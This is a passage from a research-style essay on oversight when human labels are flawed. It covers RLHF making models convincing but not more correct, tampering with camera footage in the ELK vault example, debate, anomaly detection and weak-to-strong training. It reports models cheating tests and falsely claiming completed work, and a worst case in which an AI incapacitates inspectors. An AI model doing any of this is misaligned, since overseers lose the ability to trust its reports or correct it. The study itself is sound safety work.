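*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar effect in language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to earn a reward based on human judgments. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Both tasks had correct answers, so Wen and colleagues could measure how often people were wrong.

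They recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to check the story answers, and ten students with experience of Python to check the programs. The checkers had three minutes for an answer and ten minutes for a program, and did not know whether it came from before or after training. They had access to the story, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) it was too long to read carefully in three minutes. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their work more often:

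| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong work that checkers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: model of people's judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories: model of general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

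The last column estimates the noise rate ρ₀ for wrong answers and programs, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate rose because training changed the work that labellers had to judge, so a theory that treats it as a fixed property of the labeller would not predict the rise. In the first row, the labellers did worse than a coin toss after training.

The programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test that a checker wrote. In one case, a program written before training passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the checker's first one, while the one written after training passed only 27% of the full set but all of the checker's. Carelessness does not explain the result, since the checkers spent slightly longer on programs written after training, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly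 more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models' wrong work misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes these results after examining the code. The training program cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the story at all. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify one, so the trained model could learn little except to sound convincing. When they ran the original setup themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

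Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then they reported no "reward hacking", but they defined it as reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rose while accuracy barely changed.

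The original researchers defended both choices in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check it. Their critics answered that the original paper had mentioned neither choice, although it presented its training as standard practice.

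The criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does not overturn the measurements of the human checkers, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, which had a milder version of the same fault. About a third of its problems were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

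The judge's missing story matters more for the vault than whether the setup was realistic, because a person watching hacked footage also has to judge an answer without seeing the facts. The corrected experiment improved the judge as well as the learner, so it shows that training can favour the truth when the judge can check it. Neither version closely models the vault, because the predictor there knows that the diamond is gone, while the model with the shortened stories usually did not know the answer.

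### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the argument to AI agents that do safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next is safe, and they assume that no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work. They are concerned with research tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about a future system.

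On such tasks, training on human feedback makes research look correct to reviewers. It removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to affect agents more than human researchers, because training optimises agents more strongly for approval.

This argument implies that reviewers will miss a larger proportion of the remaining errors, but not necessarily a larger number. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 90. If training removes 80 of the errors they would have caught, 20 remain, and reviewers catch ten of them. The proportion they miss has risen from 10% to 50%, but the number is still ten and the research is better overall. The danger in this case is that reviewers who still believe they catch 90% of errors will find ten and wrongly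 conclude that they have missed about one.

The number of missed errors rises only if training replaces noticeable errors with hidden ones or introduces new hidden errors. Wen and colleagues found this effect, as their models became more convincing but not more correct. In the corrected story experiment, by contrast, training replaced many wrong answers with right ones. Which outcome occurs in safety research probably depends on how often agents can earn approval more easily by being right than by seeming right.

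Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about future research and report no new experiment. They cite developers' own reports as evidence that current systems make such errors. On coding tasks that no honest attempt could complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect detection to become harder as tasks get harder.

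More reviews may not help much if the errors are correlated. Agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases, and human reviewers share biases of their own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the safety of a new agent but all rely on one unproven assumption. If that assumption is false, all ten can be wrong. Other sciences often discover such mistakes when predictions fail. In safety research, that might not happen until a dangerous system has been released.

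### Staying close to the pretrained model

Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, which might prevent the worst of this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used such a penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and found the pattern that Davis put to Wentworth, in which people's approval rose and then fell as the model moved further from that behaviour. The learned reward kept rising even as approval fell. This suggests that developers can benefit from imperfect feedback if they stop optimising early enough.

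The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π₀(x) is the probability of choosing plan x before training and π(x) is the probability afterwards, the divergence is the average of log₂(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the plans the trained system chooses.

In the vault, suppose that π₀ chooses plans at random and that training rewards any plan that looks safe. The best policy under the penalty raises the probability of every safe-looking plan by the same factor, so half of the safe-looking plans it chooses are still tampering, as before training. A search without the penalty could drift towards X and raise that share to 98%. Choosing only safe-looking plans requires log₂(1/0.02), or 5.6 bits, of divergence, and choosing only tampering requires just one bit more, 6.6. If the judge even slightly preferred the tampered footage, a weak penalty would therefore not stop the policy from choosing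 mostly tampering.

The measure is also an average, so a plan that the system rarely chooses contributes little to it. Suppose the pretrained system would choose some disastrous plan once in a million times, and the trained system chooses it once in 100 times. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.12 bits, although the disastrous plan has become 10,000 times as likely. A small divergence therefore does not limit the harm from rare plans if a single one can do enormous damage.

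A limit on how much each plan's probability can rise gives a stronger guarantee. If the AI draws 100 plans from the pretrained system and carries out one of them, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely. The one-in-a-million disaster then has a chance of at most one in 10,000. But the same limit applies to good plans. The limit works well when the pretrained system often produces good plans and rarely produces deceptive ones, which may be true of writing summaries. When good plans are as rare as tampering, any search wide enough to find a good plan will also find tampering.

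Christiano and colleagues suggest another way to use the rarity of manipulation, which they say happens only when someone selects actions very carefully. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement for you, and five years later you devote your life to making paperclips. You might see nothing wrong with how you reached that decision. But if you had watched almost any other advertisement, you would have thought that devoting your life to paperclips was a bad idea. An AI could compare the outcomes of many advertisements that you had no preference between beforehand, and give little weight to the one that produced an unusual result.

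But unusual results do not always come from manipulation. Christiano and colleagues note, for example, that people might slowly lose their sanity in most possible atmospheres, so sanity would look anomalous compared with the average over atmospheres. They would make an exception for conditions like those humans are adapted to, but they regard the whole proposal as a best guess that needs much more work.

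## What information could separate the truth from the human's answer

The proof that label errors cannot be identified from the labels alone assumes that the learner has one human answer per item and no other evidence. Reliable information about either the truth or the human's errors would help separate the two. Developers might get such information by asking more people, checking some answers independently, studying how people make mistakes, or examining the predictor itself. They might also arrange the questioning so that a few mistakes do no harm. Each approach relies on its own assumption, which may fail in exactly the cases where people are fooled.

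### Asking several people

When several people answer the same question independently, how often they agree reveals something that a single answer does not. Suppose that the diamond is there in a proportion π of some class of scenarios. Each person says "Yes" with probability a when it is there and b when it has gone, so a is 1 − ρ₁ and b is ρ₀. If three people answer each question, developers can measure how often one person says "Yes", how often two given people both do, and how often all three do:

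m₁ = πa + (1 − π)b

m₂ = πa² + (1 − π)b²

m₃ = πa³ + (1 − π)b³.

The squares and cubes appear because the three people err independently once the truth is fixed. There are now three equations and three unknowns. With m₁ = 0.62, m₂ = 0.502 and m₃ = 0.4406, for example, a and b are the two solutions of t² − st + q = 0, where

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) = 1.1 and q = sm₁ − m₂ = 0.18.

The solutions are 0.9 and 0.2, which makes π equal to 0.6. People overlook the diamond 10% of the time and miss a theft 20% of the time, and developers have learned these error rates without opening the vault. Two people per question would give developers only the first two equations, which are too few to find the rates.

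This is the simplest case of the 2C − 1 rule in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, which takes it from earlier theorems about mixtures of multinomial distributions (the distributions of counts when you draw several labels with fixed probabilities). The number of labels required quickly becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. A photograph collection with 1,000 categories would need 1,999 labels per photograph. The paper therefore proposes generating the extra labels from those of similar items, on the hypothesis that people label similar items similarly.

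Generated labels are a poor substitute for more people in the vault. The scenarios most similar to a tampered one are probably also tampered, and people will have labeled them "Yes" too. A procedure that computes new labels from the old dataset is another learner, so the two-world bound applies to it. Any improvement must come from the assumption about similar items.

Even with enough real labels, the theorem identifies the hidden classes only up to a swap of their names. The three proportions above fit equally well if the diamond is there in 40% of scenarios and people usually get it wrong, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. Assuming the two noise rates sum to less than 1 rules out the swap.

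Asking more people about a single scenario can't settle whether the diamond is there and those who say "Yes" are right, or it is gone and they are wrong. The truth is the same for every answer, so more answers only give a more precise estimate of how often people say "Yes". The equations help when developers pool scenarios where the truth varies but the error rates stay the same. Pooling perfect tampering with clumsy tampering breaks this condition because people's error rates differ between the two.

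Independence is the other condition. Three people who each err independently 20% of the time produce a wrong majority 10.4% of the time, and adding people steadily lowers the figure. Now suppose instead that everyone is wrong about the same 10% of items, and that each person errs independently often enough on the rest to be wrong 20% of the time overall. The majority then improves much less:

| People asked | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, 10% of items fool everyone |
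|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

In the last column, adding more people removes the careless mistakes but leaves the shared ones. The mistakes people make when checking a capable AI's work are probably more like those in that column than those in the one beside it. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, mistakes depended more on the question than on the person.

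Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting labels from people who might make different mistakes. It probably matters most that these people have different evidence. Eleven experts who watch the same hacked camera are no more useful for this purpose than one, and a twelfth person who has been inside the building may be more useful than all of them.

### A few answers that developers can trust

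If a guard opens the vault after an observer has answered, developers have the true label and the human label for the same item. With enough of these pairs, they can estimate the noise rates for scenarios of that kind without assuming independence. The trusted answers also show which of two hidden classes is "Yes".

This assumes that the checked scenarios represent the unchecked ones. If one scenario in 1,000 involves perfect tampering, a random sample of 100 trusted answers will include no such scenario about 90% of the time, and the estimated noise rates will look reassuring. Developers would need about 3,000 trusted answers to have a 95% chance of including one. They could save effort by checking scenarios where two trained reporters disagree, but this finds nothing if both have learned to simulate people. Tampering may also become far more common among an AI's plans than it was in the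 sample once the AI starts to search for plans that look good.

Trusted answers are also hardest to get when they would be most useful. The reporter has to evaluate a plan before the vault carries it out, when guards can't yet inspect the result. Checking afterwards gives a true label, but the diamond may already be gone. Developers could test dangerous plans in a second vault with a glass diamond, which would help as long as the real vault fails in the same ways.

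Christiano and colleagues treat a human inspector as one more sensor. In their worst case, the vault's AI, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspectors and writes their reports.

For other tasks, there may be no way to check the answer directly. Recchia and colleagues could score their participants because they chose questions with known answers. Someone who asks an AI whether an experiment shows that a future system will be safe has no known answer to compare with the AI's, and might have to wait years for one. A small set of trusted labels can correct predictable mistakes on checkable questions, such as an inclination to agree with GPT-4. Using it to correct mistakes on uncheckable questions requires assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes on both.

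### A model of how people go wrong

Someone who knew the noise rates for every item would need no trusted answers. The mixing equation can be solved for the truth:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ₀(x)) / (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)).

If people say "Yes" 70% of the time, overlook the diamond 10% of the time and miss a theft 40% of the time, the probability that the diamond is there is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If they actually miss a theft 60% of the time, the probability is 0.1/0.3, or 33%, and the likelier answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the error model, most of all when the labels carry the least information. For perfect tampering the denominator is zero, so even with a correct error model, we can learn only that the label carries no information about the diamond.

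In a 2015 essay on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, Christiano argued that the hard part is modelling their mistakes. With unlimited data and computing power, an AI could predict perfectly what a person would do, but that would not be enough to separate the person's goals from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann later made this difficulty precise in a theorem.

The same problem arises in the vault example. To know that people miss thefts that begin with repeated accesses to one memory location, developers have to know what those accesses do. But then they could tell the labelers, who would stop making the mistake. Developers can write an error model by hand that corrects for carelessness, haste and familiar biases, but they cannot easily include a mistake they share with the labelers.

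A weaker requirement is that the learner correctly accounts for what the labelers can see and what they infer from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses human feedback under this assumption, for people who observe only part of what an AI does. In some cases the feedback determines what people want, but in others an ambiguity remains however much feedback there is. It is unclear whether even this requirement is met for human evaluators of capable AI, because the learner would need a correct account of what they believe about the things they do not see.

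In a comment on a post about debate by Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, Roger Dearnaley argued for a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and when they find a task especially hard. Such mistakes are often close to random, whereas manipulation, including flattery, produces mistakes in a predictable direction. Dearnaley proposed that AI systems research these patterns and correct for them. This works only if the AI is already well-intentioned enough to do the research honestly, so his plan begins by working out how well-intentioned it must be, then testing whether it meets that standard. But the test also relies on human judgment, so some of the original difficulty remains.

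### Debate that allows for mistakes

Finding the errors may be unnecessary if the conclusion holds despite them. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and divide the dispute into smaller questions until they reach some that a person can answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from a procedure that would reach a safe conclusion if a person (the "human oracle") answered all its questions. Running the full procedure would be impractical, and debate is a way to skip most of its steps.

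The procedure can handle random mistakes by asking repeatedly, but systematic mistakes need a different approach. Irving assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the oracle's answers to them with any answers he likes.

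The rule is meant to give Bob a great deal of power. A person who answered everything correctly would differ from the real person on at most ε of the questions, so Bob can replace the real answers with the correct ones, or with those of any other imaginary person who is equally close to the real one. Alice wins only if her claim holds under all these substitutions, so a winning claim would also follow from the correct answers. This method doesn't identify the wrong answers, but accepts a conclusion only when it holds in every world that the assumption allows.

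Suppose, as an invented example, that ε is 1% and each question that people answer makes up 0.4% of the distribution. Alice has three arguments that the diamond is safe, each sufficient on its own and dependent on a different question. Bob can overturn two of the answers, which uses 0.8%, but a third would exceed the 1% limit, so Alice wins. If all three arguments also depend on whether the camera is working, he overturns that one answer and she loses. The rule rewards conclusions with independent support and exposes the kind of shared assumption that Bowkis and colleagues fear in safety research.

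Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied with a case in which the rule makes almost every claim unprovable. In his case, an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop replaces the person, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. The questions that bear on any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overturn all of them. Alice can then prove only what she could have proved without the oracle. Everyday questions may have the same problem if μ covers everything anyone might ask a person.

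The alternative is to measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can observe that distribution because the debaters generate it, but it may look nothing like the questions on which people are known to be reliable. Irving notes that debaters could concentrate on alien questions that fall mostly within the small fraction where people are wrong. In the same way, a 1% error rate over all plans can become a 50% error rate over plans that look safe.

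Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε, since for many of the questions there is no correct answer to compare with the person's. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time will sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with the ordinary ones gives some indication of ε if one knows μ, which he conceded is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the strictest standard that leaves the system useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

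Another difficulty is that Bob's set of questions is far too large to write down, so Irving proposes storing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and the judge can sample questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff has to work out his whole strategy in advance, which may be very hard, and Irving does not yet know how to let him build it as the debate proceeds.

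Debate requires a known limit on incorrect answers instead of requiring every answer to be correct. No experiment has yet established such a limit on the questions that matter to evaluators of capable AI.

### Evidence inside the predictor

The two-world proof places no restriction on x, so x can include the predictor's internal state. But the proof uses that state only as a name for the scenario. It allows a world in which the diamond has no connection with a variable that the predictor uses to forecast door sensors, footprints and the robber's later purchases. Anyone who can examine the predictor has more information than the pairs of items and labels, because they can see how each part of the state contributes to forecasts and compare those forecasts with unlabeled recordings.

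The remaining problem is to turn this into a preference for the direct translator, which penalties on a reporter's size or speed do not reliably do. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues said they were probably most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with each other.

People expect a diamond that is in the room at ten minutes to be there at eleven, unless something happens. Both reporters' answers will fit this expectation. Suppose the predictor has one artificial neuron for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a strong connection from the first to the second. The direct translator reads its answers off these two neurons, so they agree because of that connection. The human simulator's answers agree because it forecasts the footage and then looks for a coherent story that a person would believe about it.

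One can always confirm that answers are consistent by running the system on many inputs. Christiano and colleagues use *reason* to mean something that shows the answers must be consistent without running every input, such as the connection between the two neurons. They suggest three ways to use reasons. Two of these are to train for reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or for those whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor rather than the reporter.

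The third suggestion is to treat the reason for a reporter's consistency as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are thinking about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the corresponding parts. If only one reporter in a million would satisfy H, developers should believe H when they find a reason for consistency that is well over a million times more likely under H than for a randomly chosen reporter. The simulator's consistency provides little evidence for H, because a search for consistent stories would succeed whether or not H were true. Christiano and colleagues called the approach "unfortunately pretty vague" and had no definition of a reason.

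### From reasons to mechanistic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed the idea into *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) describes the approach as looking for strange events inside a neural network that might warn of a sudden betrayal.

In the vault, developers would start with trusted scenarios in which the predictor consistently forecasts a visible diamond. They would look for an explanation of this pattern in the predictor's workings. In ordinary cases, that explanation would depend on the diamond staying where it was. If a new plan also leads to footage of a safe diamond, they would check whether the same explanation covers it. Footage that depends on corrupted memory has a different explanation and should raise an alarm.

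Such an alarm can work without anyone finding the diamond among the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues had already said they were mainly interested in the causal history of what appears on camera. People might look well because they are well, because the camera is pointed at a moving picture, or because actors have replaced them. A reporter does not need to identify which of the strange histories occurred. It may say that the footage looks normal by chance, as long as it does not give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

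The method still relies on a form of trusted answer, because developers need to know that the reference scenarios contain no successful tampering. If some do, the explanation may include tampering as one of the normal ways to produce the picture. An alarm would also indicate only that something is unusual, and harmless changes can be unusual too.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledged that it lacked an adequate notion of "explanation" and gave the search for one as a major reason for writing. ARC pursued a theory of *heuristic arguments*, which estimate how a computation behaves from its structure. These estimates lack the certainty of a proof and can be revised. Other researchers tried cruder detectors that need no such theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used a model's internal features to flag inputs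 that differed from its training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

By mid-2026, anomaly detection had become an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC publication that presents one researcher's view, says that nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. The work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

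ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. An evaluator makes that assumption when they find few errors on 100 random inputs and conclude that errors are rare, as does anyone who trains a reporter on easy scenarios and trusts it on hard ones. ARC's guiding conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any network design there is an estimator that uses the network's structure and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

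One of ARC's best results so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Given the weights, an algorithm estimates the network's average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. But the guarantee is an average over randomly chosen weights, and the weights of trained networks are not random. For trained networks, ARC wants to identify the structure that training adds and supply it to the estimator. According to the same account, researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

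ARC intends to track how the structure forms during training instead of searching for it in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings equally well, no inspection of the finished predictor would reliably reveal the information it has about the diamond.

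*Returning to ARC*, which the organisation's returning executive director wrote in the second half of 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour by training, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and expects that failure would probably become clear within six to twelve months.

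In a footnote, ARC's director says they still believe in the older aim, which is that explanations would let developers train models on the causes of what they observe. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, the director says, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. A theorist who spent a little over a year at ARC became sceptical of the programme and wrote a series called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

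The network's internal state is therefore the most promising extra source of evidence in principle, though methods for using it are the least developed. Simpler methods that train a small classifier on it already work in some experiments, but they usually need their own labels.

### What the recovered variable means

A method that recovers a hidden variable may not have recovered the truth. Suppose that the diamond is there in 50% of scenarios, visibly gone in 40%, and gone in the other 10% while a hacked camera shows it in place. The three people who answer each question misread the footage 10% of the time, independently of each other. The three equations then give π = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which would mean that the diamond is there in 60% of scenarios and people are wrong 10% of the time. The true figures are 50% and 18%.

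The calculation is correct. A hidden variable does make people's answers agree, and its value is "Yes" in 60% of scenarios. But that variable is whether the footage shows a diamond. Given the footage, people err independently of each other, so the model would fit perfectly with three people or three thousand, and no one could tell from their answers that they were all describing the footage rather than the diamond itself.

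A similar error is possible inside the predictor. Suppose the predictor has one variable for the diamond and another for the image of a diamond on the screen. A reporter could take "the diamond is in the room" to refer to the second variable and report that variable accurately. It would contain no model of the labeler and would never misstate what the predictor had computed. If the training labels included some successful tampering, this reporter would match them better than one that read the variable for the diamond, because the labels are true under the meaning it gives the phrase.

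A large predictor may allow a great many such reinterpretations. If 10¹³ yes-or-no variables were unrelated to the diamond and behaved like coin tosses, about 9.5 million of them would match 20 labels by chance, but fewer than one on average would match 44. If a reporter may combine two variables by some fixed rule, developers need about twice as many labels. More data therefore removes accidental matches fairly quickly as long as the reporter can only use simple combinations, but it does not remove the variable for the image, whose match with the labels is not accidental.

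The reporter at the far end of the range works out what a person would say and then picks whichever reading of the predictor's state makes that answer true, so it is a human simulator with an extra step. Christiano and colleagues see a similar danger for interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. If a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find.

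Requiring that the predictor use a variable limits this freedom. Christiano and colleagues list as one sign that a model knows a fact that some feature of its computation reliably accompanies the fact and, because it does, helps the model achieve a low loss. A variable that matches only by coincidence fails this test. The variable for the diamond passes, but so does the variable for the screen image, since the predictor needs it to forecast footage. Developers who had narrowed the possibilities to these two could separate them with one trusted answer about one tampered scenario. Inspecting the predictor and collecting reliable labels are more useful together than apart, because inspection reduces the number of candidates and developers can then use a few labels to choose among the rest.

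A person's other beliefs can help in a similar way. In an example that Christiano and colleagues call unrealistic, a predictor describes the world in terms of quarks, the particles inside atomic nuclei. Nobody could specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, but people know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and that they come from the earth's mantle. A few such facts might single out one family of arrangements, which people could then check against everything else they know about diamonds. It is difficult, however, to state the facts in a way that a simulator of human beliefs does not also satisfy.

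All of this assumes that something in the predictor matches the human concept. Christiano and colleagues consider people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes influenza, and who ask a predictor that models viruses whether miasma was present at a party. If ten guests caught the disease from each other, "Yes" is roughly right, because something real produced the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a terrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, "No" is better, even though people would see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues would not count a failure on such a question as a serious objection to a method, because the concept of miasma does not give every question a definite answer.

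Physical objects are more robust, even for a predictor that has no single variable for them. Suppose the predictor represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05. It is plainly false that the chair looks the same at 7:06 because nothing has happened to it. A reporter could get this right without settling what a chair is, even though people may disagree about what makes a chair the same chair, particularly if the thief replaces it one small piece at a time.

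## What experiments show about students that learn from flawed labels

The two-world bound does not determine which function a particular network will learn from flawed labels, so researchers study this with experiments. The usual experiment is weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model (the supervisor) labels the data in place of a human, and a stronger model (the student) learns from those labels. Because the experimenters have the correct answers, they can check which of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats.

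### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and ran it at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

They began by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels, which means that they continued its training on a single task. This model became the supervisor and labelled a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes. A large model then learned from those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

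PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (copy's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that simulates its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as the copy scores 1. In a small experiment with photographs, the supervisor was right about 56.6% of the pictures, the student about 64.2% and the copy about 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the copy, which gives it a score of about 0.415.

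The main experiments covered three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, all yes-or-no | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size |
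| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, plus stopping at the best moment: 30% to 40% |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, so they had not become perfect simulators of them. Results were poorest on the preference task, which is also the closest to how developers train chatbots. But the answer key for that task consisted of people's preferences, which a perfect human simulator would have matched. The task therefore measures how well a student avoids copying a weak model's mistakes, but not whether it would avoid copying a person's.

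The confidence reward in the first row is an extra loss term that encourages the student to be confident in its own prediction, even if the label contradicts it. This helps if the student already leans towards the truth. But the term rewards confidence in false predictions too, so a student that leaned towards what people say would become more confident of that.

### How many mistakes the students repeated

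Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly and do no better than it. Their students had limited data and trained on it only briefly. Even so, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, often rose and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. The fall began well before the student had seen all the data once.

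On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels would have lost 10 of those points.

We can work out how many mistakes a student repeats from two figures, its accuracy and how often it agrees with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a fraction w of yes-or-no questions, and the student repeats a fraction q of those mistakes. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student must do one or the other. Therefore

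agreement − accuracy = wq − w(1 − q) = w(2q − 1).

A perfect simulator has q = 1, and a student that always tells the truth has q = 0. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student is right 80% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 80% of the time, then q is one half. This means the student repeats half of the supervisor's mistakes even though it is ten percentage points more accurate.

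Burns and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the student's agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. With the confidence reward, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy in a few settings, so those students repeated fewer than half of the errors. Some of the repetition may not be imitation, because two models can independently make the same mistake on a hard question. Even a student trained on correct labels would share some mistakes with the supervisor.

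Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. If only the ability to simulate the supervisor mattered, we would expect larger students to repeat more of them, since a larger model could represent a small one more accurately. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller models when data is limited. If so, the result depends on the kind of mistake the supervisor makes.

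### The same error rate with different errors

The experiments kept the number of errors fixed and changed which labels were wrong. One test used the numbers that a mid-sized GPT-4 model computes internally as it reads science questions. The supervisor was a simple linear classifier that used only some of these numbers, and the student was a linear classifier that used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the numbers its supervisor didn't use.

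A student trained on this supervisor's labels was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. A student trained instead on correct labels, randomly flipped to give the same error rate, became much more accurate than its labels. Another test combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student then did about as well as that supervisor had done before the flips. It had removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it recovered the supervisor's usual answer.

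A similar test on the language benchmarks compared labels from a real weak model with several artificial sets that had the same error rate. The artificial sets had errors on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions that a strong model answered correctly and most confidently. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned to get long questions wrong when the errors were on the longest questions.

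Burns and colleagues then made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer as someone's opinion. With ordinary training, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence reward, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real improvement.

These tests are strong evidence that students copy errors they can easily predict, but weaker evidence for the fifth premise of the simulation argument, that a model will predict errors by modelling the person who makes them. A student can copy a stated opinion by reading one word, and it can learn to answer long questions incorrectly without modelling a supervisor.

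### Correct labels on easy questions

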